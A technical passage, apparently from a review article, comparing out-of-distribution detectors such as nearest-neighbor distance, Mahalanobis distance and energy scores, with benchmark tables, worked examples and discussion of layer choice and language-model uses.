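A Gaussian describes the data globally, while the distance to neighbors depends only on nearby data. Giving each cluster its own mean solves the problem for Mahalanobis distance, because the input in the gap is then five standard deviations from the nearest mean. But this requires labels that separate the clusters, so it fails if a single class "bird" contains both close-ups of perched birds and distant flocks, or if the reference set consists of unlabeled prompts. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a global and a local score on the same pretrained features.

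### The 2022 detector

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turned this idea into a detector for trained classifiers. It has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their penultimate-layer feature vectors.
2. Divide each vector by its length and store the result.
3. Do the same to the new input's feature vector, which gives z.
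4. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances.
5. Use the distance to the k-th closest vector, z₍ₖ₎, as the OOD score.

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Some versions use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, this gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance, because the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance.

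Setting the threshold requires only in-distribution data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the distance from each reference vector to its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set, then sets the threshold at a high percentile of these distances. If the reference set is the training data, this threshold may be too strict, since a network often maps its training images closer together than new ones.

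### Choosing k

If the score used only the closest vector, one odd or mislabeled training image could make a nearby OOD input look ordinary. With k = 50, an input gets a low score only if 50 reference vectors are close to it.

The k-th distance also gives an estimate of density, meaning how crowded the reference data are around the input. Draw a ball around z that just reaches the k-th neighbor. It holds k of the n stored vectors, and dividing this share by the ball's volume gives

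p̂(z) = k / (c · n · rₖ(z)^(m−1))

Here m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length one all lie on the surface of a sphere. A larger k reduces noise by averaging over more neighbors, but it also widens the ball, and eventually the estimate blurs crowded and empty regions together. Sun and colleagues found that the average distance to the k nearest vectors worked about as well as the k-th distance in their tests, and they preferred the k-th distance because of its link to density.

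They also prove that a threshold on rₖ matches the best possible decision rule based on these density estimates, assuming that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the reference data are sparse. Near-OOD inputs break this assumption because they lie close to the reference data. For example, photographs of an unfamiliar dog breed would probably land among those of familiar breeds.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k depends on the number of stored vectors. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, it fell from 1,000 to 10, which is the same fraction of the stored set. The chosen values don't follow class size, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500.

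Tuning k doesn't require realistic OOD images. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), Ghosal, Sun and Li used images of random noise to choose k = 20 for both CIFAR datasets, and found that results changed little over a moderate range of k.

### Storage and search

The detector has to store the whole reference set. Storing 2,048 features at four bytes each for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. A Mahalanobis detector's class means and covariance matrix for the same network take about 25 megabytes. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, the stored vectors take only about 100 megabytes.

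Search also takes time. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast similarity search, and measured 10.3 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence. With 1% of the vectors, the time fell to 7.0 milliseconds and the detector missed 54.3% of OOD images instead of 54.7%. Zhang and colleagues, however, list nearest-neighbor distance among the methods that can slow inference by orders of magnitude. The slowdown probably depends heavily on the search software and hardware.

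*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out another limitation. The stored vectors do not reduce to a summary of fixed size, so whoever updates the reference set has to maintain an index of all of them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features from training examples can expose a system to privacy attacks, which would matter for a detector built on medical scans or users' messages.

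### The 2022 results

Sun and colleagues compared the detectors on the same ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector missed at the 95% threshold. LSUN and Places365 contain scene photographs, and iSUN contains natural images resized to match CIFAR's.

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
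| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.7% | 54.4% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN | 45.2% | 10.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN | 54.6% | 27.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 66.5% | 55.2% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 | 62.5% | 42.8% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest-neighbor distance had the best average across the five collections because it never did badly, though it wasn't the best on any of them. Mahalanobis distance beat it on three, including house numbers, but missed most of the LSUN and Places365 images, where energy was best. Nearest-neighbor distance is therefore useful for someone who doesn't know what kind of unusual input to expect, but Mahalanobis distance is better for someone who expects house numbers.

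The average is misleading on ImageNet too. With an ordinary ResNet-50, nearest-neighbor distance missed an average of 54.7% of OOD images across four collections, compared with 58.4% for energy and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Its lead over energy came entirely from textures, where it missed 10.9% and energy missed 53.7%. Energy did better on the other three collections and had a higher average AUROC (0.862 against 0.844).

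### Later comparisons

The ImageNet collections in that test were mostly far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues added harder collections in 2023. The table shows AUROCs from their benchmark for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
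| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbor distance was the best near-OOD detector among the scores that need no retraining. On ImageNet, it did worse than softmax confidence on near-OOD images, though it did well on far-OOD ones. Many of ImageNet's classes are similar, so an image from a new class probably has plenty of close neighbors.

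Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a related pattern among 22 other scores. On convolutional networks (image networks that scan for local patterns), scores based on logits did best with near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images differed more from the training data. The 22 scores did not include plain nearest-neighbor distance, but they did include NNGuide, a geometric score that combines similarity to neighbors with the classifier's output.

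The Mahalanobis distance has also improved since 2022. The main argument for nearest neighbors was that they need no assumption about the shape of the data, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class is Gaussian. Sun and colleagues checked this with the Henze-Zirkler test for multivariate Gaussian data, and the features of every class failed. But with thousands of images per class, the test can fail data that is only slightly non-Gaussian, so the result doesn't show how much the assumption harms detection. Part of the harm on ImageNet came instead from differences in the lengths of the feature vectors. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ removes these differences by normalizing the vectors.

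Normalization doesn't account for the whole difference. Ghosal and colleagues normalized the features for both methods on a DenseNet, another convolutional network. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set, Mahalanobis distance missed 56.9% of OOD images, compared with 47.2% for nearest-neighbor distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) also found that nearest-neighbor distance was more accurate and faster than Mahalanobis distance on penultimate-layer features, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

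Nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distance sometimes perform almost equally well. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) used both to find abnormal frames in surveillance video. When the reference footage came from the same dataset as the test footage, the AUROC was 0.707 for nearest neighbors and 0.704 for Mahalanobis distance. When it came from a different dataset, both fell to chance, at 0.505 and 0.497. The features mostly described the scene, so normal and abnormal frames from a new camera were both far from the reference footage.

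### Normalization and compact features

Nearest-neighbor distance depends even more on normalization than Mahalanobis distance does. Sun and colleagues found that normalizing the features of an ImageNet network reduced the share of missed OOD images by 61 percentage points, from about 99% to about 38%.

Scaling feature vectors to unit length before measuring distance helps because ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors than unusual ones, and long vectors lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose a stored vector has length 20. An ordinary input of the same length, at an angle of 60 degrees to it, is 20 units away. An unusual input of length 8, at an angle of 70 degrees, is only 18.8 units away, so it is scored as more ordinary. After normalization, the distances are 1.00 for the ordinary input and 1.15 for the unusual one, so the unusual input is correctly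 scored as less ordinary.

The detector also works better when the network packs each class tightly. Sun and colleagues trained a second network with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. The average share missed on the CIFAR-10 task fell from 29.2% to 11.1%. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 100. Mahalanobis distance also improved, missing 16.5% on the contrastive features.

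Packing classes tightly can also hurt OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that this happens with CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each class's features toward a single center.

### Sparse regions

Nearest-neighbor distance can score rare inputs as unusual even if they belong to the reference set. If the earlier example had a third cluster of only 30 points, far from the other two, then with k = 50 the 50th neighbor of any input in that cluster would lie in another cluster. The detector would therefore give a high score to every ordinary member of the small cluster. A k below 30 avoids this but makes the score noisier. A Mahalanobis detector with a separate mean for each class is less affected, because a class of 30 points still has its own mean.

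An older method, the local outlier factor, corrects for this by comparing the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbors. When Sun and colleagues tested it on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, it missed 40.1% of OOD images, against 11.1% for plain nearest-neighbor distance. But CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, which is rare in real collections of photographs or user requests, so the correction had little chance to help in this test.

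### High dimensions and subspaces

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. In a 2,048-dimensional unit cube, the average is 18.5 but the standard deviation is still about 0.24, so all pairs are about equally far apart. In an illustration from Ghosal and colleagues, 50,000 points are scattered evenly through that cube, and a smaller cube must have sides 99.6% as long to hold ten of them, so a point's neighborhood spans almost the full range of every dimension.

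They also bound the error of a density estimate based on the k-th neighbor. It grows no faster than

(k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)

where N is the number of stored vectors and m the number of features. With k = 50 and N = 50,000, the first term is 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.98 in 342 dimensions, the size of their DenseNet's feature vectors. More data hardly helps, because halving the first term in 342 dimensions would take 2³⁴² times as many images.

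Nearest-neighbor detectors work despite this because real features don't fill their space evenly. A few directions can hold most of the variance, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet. The bound's worst case is therefore too pessimistic, but the remaining directions can still add noise to every distance.

Ghosal and colleagues' remedy, subspace nearest neighbor, changes how the network trains. An ordinary classifier computes each class's logit by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products. Theirs adds up only the s largest products for each class. If the products are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, the ordinary sum is 4.5, and with s = 2 it is 5. On the DenseNet, the best setting kept a quarter of the features for each class. After training, the detector still computes the usual normalized distance over all the features, but the network has learned to rely on fewer of them at a time.

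With CIFAR-100 as the reference set, this reduced the share of OOD images missed from 47.2% to 31.3%, and classification accuracy rose slightly. The share fell less on a ResNet-50, from 53.1% to 46.0%. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as near-OOD data, it fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, but the energy score on an ordinary network missed about the same share, 50.6%.

When Ghosal and colleagues kept a random quarter of the features instead of the most relevant ones, the detector missed 42.2% of OOD images on the CIFAR-100 task. When they kept the least relevant quarter, it missed 64.0%. Keeping a random quarter still gave about a third of the full gain, so part of the benefit may come simply from training with fewer features. Keeping only 5% made detection worse than keeping a quarter, presumably because the network lost information that separates ordinary inputs from unusual ones.

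Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoided retraining by projecting the features onto the principal components with the most variance before computing the scores. On convolutional networks, this improved NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons and plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64. On fine-tuned vision transformers, it mainly gave small gains to scores based on logits. The projection also discards the low-variance directions in which Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal for detecting house numbers, so it may make some unusual inputs easier to detect and others harder.

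## Energy scores

Energy combines all of a classifier's logits into one number, which is low when at least one logit is large. Computing it takes one run of the classifier and no stored activations. The reference set affects an energy detector only through the network's training and the choice of threshold. Given a new reference set, such as the prompts from a safety test, an energy detector can therefore only change its threshold, while a nearest-neighbor detector can store the new activations and compare inputs with them.

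### From logits to energy

For a classifier with K classes and an input x with logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), the energy is

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

where log is the natural logarithm and the temperature T is a positive number, usually 1. Higher energy means a more unusual input. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the Helmholtz free energy of a system whose possible states have energies −f₁, −f₂ and so on.

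The exponential makes the largest logit, f_max, dominate the sum. With T = 1, the energy lies between −f_max − log K and −f_max, and for ten classes log K is only about 2.3. A temperature near zero brings the energy closer to −f_max, while a very high one makes the ranking depend on the average logit. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made detection worse. They kept T = 1, so there is no temperature to tune.

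Suppose one input has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another has 6, −2 and −3. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both inputs get a softmax confidence of 0.9995. Their energies are about −10 and −6, so energy ranks the second as more unusual.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence, with T = 1, gives the exact relation between the two scores:

log p_max = f_max − log Σₖ exp(fₖ) = f_max + E

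In the example, the log of the softmax confidence is 10 − 10.0005 for the first input and 6 − 6.0005 for the second. Liu and colleagues argue that adding f_max to the energy weakens softmax confidence as a detector. Ordinary inputs tend to have a higher f_max and a lower energy than out-of-distribution inputs, so the two differences largely cancel.

### Results on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images and a WideResNet (a wider ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but the images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The table compares confidence and energy on the same network.

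| OOD images | Missed, softmax | Missed, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| House numbers | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Average of six collections | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

On average, energy missed far fewer out-of-distribution images than softmax confidence at the 95% threshold, but its AUROC was barely higher, and it was lower on house numbers and textures. On textures, energy would therefore miss more images than softmax confidence at some stricter thresholds, which flag more of the ordinary images.

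The advantage also depends on how unusual the images are. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) compared the scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Energy reduced the average share missed on three far-OOD collections from 51.5% to 38.4%, but raised the share missed on the near-OOD images of NINCO from 56.9% to 60.6%. This agrees with the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, where energy and softmax confidence had almost the same AUROC on near-OOD images. A picture of an unfamiliar bird probably produces a large "bird" logit, which makes the energy low too.

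### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". If that were true in general, an input with low energy would be typical of the training data.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the derivation behind this idea. Any energy function defines a probability density if we put

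p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. Taking logarithms gives −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z. Since Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by this density.

But this p(x) is a density constructed from the network's own logits, and nothing in the derivation makes it match the density of the training data. Liu and colleagues fill the gap with an argument about training. An ordinary classifier's loss for an image of class y is

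−log p_y = −f_y − E(x)

Training on the cross-entropy loss raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Since the correct logit usually dominates the sum in the energy score for training images, "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" concludes that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data overall.

The loss doesn't determine the energy, however. Adding a constant c to every logit of an input raises f_y by c and lowers E by c, so the loss stays the same, and c can differ between inputs. Adding 8 to each logit of the second input in the earlier example gives 14, 6 and 5, with an energy of about −14. That input now looks more ordinary than the first, although its class probabilities and loss haven't changed.

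In practice, gradient descent makes little use of this freedom. The loss's gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes, so training moves the logits apart without moving them up or down as a group. With plain gradient descent and a linear last layer, the average logit therefore depends only on the starting weights, whose influence shrinks if training also penalizes large weights. Averaging log pₖ = fₖ + E over the classes shows that if the average logit is the same for every input, energy equals the average log-probability across classes, up to a constant. In such a network, energy uses more of the softmax output than the top probability alone, but it is still a function of the class probabilities and doesn't measure how common the input is.

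Burapacheep and Li write that many such scores "cannot be rigorously interpreted" as likelihoods. Li also co-wrote the 2020 energy paper. They propose a training method that scales every feature vector to length one and models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution around a mean direction. This distribution is a spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. If the features follow this model and the classes are equally common, the energy equals the negative log density of the features, up to scaling and a constant. This result applies to the density of the features, not of the images, and depends on how well the model fits the features.

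Even an exact density can be a poor detector. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with a perfect classifier that separates the reference data from uniform random noise. Telling photographs from noise is easy, but it doesn't help much in telling photographs of cats from photographs of street signs. In the paper's tests, PixelCNN++, a model that estimates densities directly, had an AUROC of only 0.07 with CIFAR-10 as the reference set and house numbers as the OOD data, because it usually gave the house numbers the higher density.

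Differences between classes' average logits can also distort energy. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits on ordinary data regardless of the evidence for them, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. If the averages are 3, 0 and 0, an input with logits (8, 0, 0) has a raw energy of −8.0 and looks more ordinary than one with logits (0, 7, 0), whose energy is −7.0. After centering, the logits become (5, 0, 0) and (−3, 7, 0), with energies of −5.0 and −7.0, so the order reverses.

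### Training with outliers

The freedom to shift logits has a use. A second training term can set the energy of each input without disturbing the class probabilities. Liu and colleagues took a finished classifier and trained it for ten more passes through the data, adding outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing any CIFAR images. The added term penalizes ordinary images whose energy is above a margin m_in and outliers whose energy is below a margin m_out:

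max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for ordinary images and −5 for outliers. An ordinary image with an energy of −11 therefore adds a penalty of 144, and an outlier with an energy of −7 adds 4.

Energy training reduced the average share of OOD images missed from 33.0% to 3.3% and hardly changed classification accuracy. Outlier exposure, the earlier method by Hendrycks and colleagues that trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes for outliers, missed 8.5%. On CIFAR-100, energy training missed 47.6% and outlier exposure missed 58.1%.

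Bitterwolf and colleagues showed what this training converges to. Suppose an image has a probability p of coming from the reference set and 1 − p of coming from the outlier collection. Its expected penalty is

p · (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) · (m_out − E)²

which is smallest at

E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out

With the CIFAR-10 margins, the energy is −23 for an image that certainly belongs to the reference set, −5 for one that certainly belongs to the outliers, and −14 for one equally likely to belong to either. The energy is then a rescaling of p, the probability that an image belongs to the reference set. Ranking images by energy is therefore equivalent to ranking them with a discriminator, a two-class classifier trained to separate the reference images from the outliers. This holds only if training reaches the best possible solution, which real training only approximates.

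The detector's behavior therefore depends on which outliers it trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with OpenImages, a large photograph collection, instead of 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn over offensive content. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, the energy-trained detector missed 18.6% of OOD images on average over seven test collections, while the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier missed 53.0%. On images from CIFAR-100, however, the energy-trained detector missed 65.6% and the ordinary classifier 60.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the energy-trained detector missed 92.8% and the ordinary classifier 80.6%, and energy training also lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points.

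The discriminator view suggests why. A small photograph of an unfamiliar animal may look more like CIFAR-10 than like the typical outlier, so the discriminator gives it a high p. Classification confidence can help with such images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an eleventh class for outliers. Scoring by the eleventh class alone, which has the same ideal ranking as energy training, missed 72.0% of the CIFAR-100 images. Scoring by the largest of the ten ordinary class probabilities, which combines p with the classifier's confidence, missed 55.2%.

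### Directions that the logits discard

Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate-layer features, so some changes in those features may not affect the energy. Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. The feature vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 50) are 50 units apart but produce the same logits and therefore the same energy.

Whenever a network has more features than classes, some directions in feature space leave all the logits unchanged. These directions form the null space of the last layer, whose dimension is at least the number of features minus the number of classes. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the features of an OOD input differ from those of an ordinary one only within the null space,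 the two inputs have identical energies.

Unlike energy scores, distance scores are computed from the features themselves, so they respond to directions that the logits discard. The network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied had 512 features and ten classes, so its logits discard at least 502 dimensions. These dimensions probably overlap heavily with the low-variance directions that helped detect house numbers.

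Isaac-Medina and colleagues identify a second weakness. Moving the activations in some directions outside the null space changes the logits only slightly. If σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the last layer's weight matrix, a step of length L along the corresponding right singular vector changes the logit vector by only σL.

They tried to fix both problems. To shrink the null space, they inserted a linear layer that compresses the features before they reach the final layer. To strengthen the weakest response, they added a penalty proportional to 1/σ to the training loss. They tested these changes only on three methods that already train an energy-based detector with synthetic outliers, so the results don't show the gain over plain energy.

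VOS, one of the three methods, missed 33.3% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 with its original 128 features. Compressing them to 96 reduced this to 29.9%, and also adding the penalty reduced it to 25.5%. But compressing them to 10, which leaves the last layer with no null space, raised it to 37.2%. On CIFAR-100, where the original null space has only 28 dimensions (128 minus 100, though the paper gives 18), compressing the features to 100 made almost no difference. With a different method on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compression and the penalty together reduced the share missed from 40.0% to 35.9%, while the penalty alone raised it to 65.9%.

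These results are evidence that the last layer's weights matter, but weaker evidence that the null space is the problem. The extra layer is linear, so the combined map from the original 128 features to ten logits still discards at least 118 dimensions. Any gain must come from how the extra layer changes the features the network learns. Isaac-Medina and colleagues also used a single random seed and reported results for the best penalty weight in each CIFAR setting, which tends to overstate improvements.

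### A test on plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested energy on a less tidy reference set than small photographs of ten everyday classes. It used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, labeled as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the leaves. The OOD images were cars, textures and, as the near-OOD set, flowers. The methods that use outliers all trained on the same 1,600 images of other objects. The table shows AUROCs.

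| Detector | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, ordinary training | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy training with outliers | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The plain energy score and softmax confidence were both near chance on cars and worse than chance on flowers, so flowers tended to score as more in-distribution than apple leaves. At the 95% threshold, plain energy missed 99.6% of the flowers. These results don't support Shah's claim that plain energy is a meaningful improvement over softmax confidence.

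The features held more information than the logits did. When Shah scored the flowers by cosine distance to their five nearest neighbors among the training features of the same ordinary classifier, the AUROC was 0.81. Softmax confidence had a much lower AUROC, reported as 0.58 in the text and 0.415 in the results table. This difference would be expected if the last layer discards directions that separate flowers from leaves, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

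Energy training reduced the share of flowers missed to 21.2%, while balanced accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. The AUROC of nearest-neighbor distance also rose to 0.98, which shows that the training changed the features. Replacing softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class helped considerably without training on any outliers. Unlike the softmax loss, the loss for these outputs changes when a constant is added to every logit, because each output has to be low on its own for an image outside its class. This may partly explain the gain.

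Shah treats the extra outlier class as an upper bound because it relies on labeled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy training used the same labeled outliers. By the argument of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the extra class and energy training should lead to the same ideal ranking. The gap between 0.999 and 0.952 probably reflects the training procedure, since the extra-class network started from the ImageNet weights while energy training fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. Shah ran only small hyperparameter searches, so more tuning could change the order of the methods.

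### When the classes are tokens

In a language model, the same formula gives an energy at every position in a text. The sum runs over tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of ten or a thousand classes, so the number of plausible continuations affects the energy much more. If one token has a logit of 18 after "The capital of France is" and the other tokens add almost nothing to the sum, the energy is about −18. If a thousand first names each have a logit of 12 after "Her name was", the energy is about −18.9. The second position has the lower energy even though the model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand names.

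Energy is also closely related to perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. The surprise at each token is

−log p(token) = −f_token − E

If the chosen token has a logit of 15 and the energy is −17, the surprise is 2. A logit of 5 with an energy of −7 gives the same surprise. Perplexity averages surprise over the text, so, like softmax confidence, it doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, whereas energy does.

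The density argument for energy is weaker for language models. Energy was meant to stand in for the input probability that an ordinary classifier lacks, but a language model already assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Its training loss also stays the same when every logit at a position rises by the same constant, so the loss alone doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, which is the information energy adds to perplexity.

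The null space is less of a problem, since vocabularies usually have more tokens than feature vectors have dimensions. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the last layer need not discard any direction, though it may still respond weakly to some.

Researchers have mostly used energy in language models to look for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) uses Liu and colleagues' score, computed over the vocabulary, as a baseline that needs only one run of the model. *Semantic Energy* (2025) averages the energy of the tokens in each generated answer, then combines the averages for answers that have the same meaning. Lower energy indicates less uncertainty about that meaning. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) computes energy at intermediate layers and generates text from the layer where it is lowest. It also states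 that energy can be read as a density only if the network has been trained appropriately.

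## Which layers and which image networks give usable distances

Besides choosing a distance formula, someone building a distance-based detector has to decide which layer to take feature vectors from, whether to normalize them, which pretrained network to start from, and whether to fine-tune it on the reference set's classes.

The choice of layer and network can matter more than the choice of score. Janiak and colleagues computed the plain Mahalanobis distance in the same way on the last layer of 21 image networks, with ImageNet as the reference set. The share of OOD images missed ranged from 25.3% on the best network to 56.5% on the worst. The ten detectors they compared differed less, with average miss rates across the networks from 37.2% to 51.6%.

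### What layers keep and discard

The early layers of an image network respond to edges, colors and simple textures. Later layers combine these into parts of objects and then into categories. Each layer works from the output of the one before it, so later layers can't recover information that one layer drops. Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so preserve early information for longer.

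Training a network to classify can remove the information that marks an input as unusual. Suppose the network that separates trucks from cars has a hidden feature that responds to fur and is zero on every training image. The gradient of the classification loss for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so the loss never changes the weights that carry the fur feature to the next layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks them toward zero. A picture of a dog activates the fur feature strongly, but this barely changes the next layer's activations.

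Distances in early layers can mislead because these layers keep almost everything about the image, including the background and lighting. A dog on grass may therefore lie closer to a cow on grass than to a dog on a sofa. The last layer discards most of this information, so its distances follow the classes more closely.

Some evidence suggests that discarding information can also help. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment in which Harun and colleagues controlled how tightly a network packed each class during training. Tighter packing improved OOD detection but made the features less useful on new data. The improvement makes sense because any remaining deviation is larger relative to a tighter reference cluster. Whether training to classify helps or hurts detection then depends on whether OOD inputs still deviate from that cluster.

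### Energy at every layer

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to the activations of each layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At a hidden layer, the formula's sum is over activations instead of class logits, so the resulting score has no direct link to the classes. The score is roughly the negative of the largest activation.

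They first tested how well the best hidden layer could do. For each OOD image set, they used the true labels (ordinary or OOD) to pick the layer with the highest AUROC. They reversed the score for layers that gave OOD images lower energy than ordinary ones. The result is an upper limit, since a real user has no labeled OOD images for choosing the layer or the score's direction.

They also tried to combine the layers without OOD examples. Each image gets a list of energies, one per layer, and a second detector measures how unusual this list is compared with the training images' lists. The table shows AUROCs for two choices of second detector.

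| OOD images | Energy of the logits | Best hidden layer, chosen with OOD labels | All layers, Mahalanobis | All layers, nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD average | 0.876 | 0.903 | 0.665 | 0.851 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.928 |
| House numbers | 0.918 | 0.985 | 0.943 | 0.896 |
| Textures | 0.895 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.875 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.637 | 0.860 |
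| Far-OOD average | 0.912 | 0.960 | 0.876 | 0.890 |

The best hidden layer beat the logits on every dataset, but neither combination beat the logits on average. The Mahalanobis version did better on digits, house numbers and textures but failed on scenes. Both combinations improved on the layer ensemble of Lee and colleagues, which averaged an AUROC of 0.604 on near-OOD images and 0.739 on far-OOD images.

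Even when OOD labels are used to choose the best hidden layer, it doesn't always beat the logits. Guglielmo and Masana repeated the comparison with three kinds of network, four reference sets and both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The best hidden layer beat the logits in 16 of the 24 cases, and six of the eight losses were on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set, the best hidden layer of a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.716 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.809 for the logits.

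Hidden layers have a clearer advantage when only the appearance of an image changes. The best hidden layer beat the logits at detecting all 19 types of alteration to CIFAR-10 images, including blur, fog and noise. For changes in brightness, its AUROC was 0.830, compared with 0.565 for the logits. A classifier learns to label a dog correctly whether the image is bright or dark, so its logits should hardly react to brightness, while early layers do. This sensitivity is useful for detecting a badly adjusted camera, but it produces false alarms on a benchmark that counts altered images as in-distribution.

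Guglielmo and Masana also trained networks to have discriminative energies at every convolutional layer, using ImageNet pictures as outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, the AUROC on far-OOD images rose from 0.849 to 0.985, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. On four of the 19 kinds of altered images, the network trained this way did worse than the logits of an ordinary one. Because the method needs outliers during training, its results depend on which outliers are chosen, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found for energy training.

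### Combining layers without OOD examples

Scores from different layers have different scales, so adding them lets the layer with the largest numbers dominate. Lee and colleagues learned a weight for each layer, which requires OOD or adversarial examples. An alternative proposed in 2021 converts each layer's score into a p-value, the share of reference inputs with a score at least as high. All p-values lie between 0 and 1, so no weights are needed.

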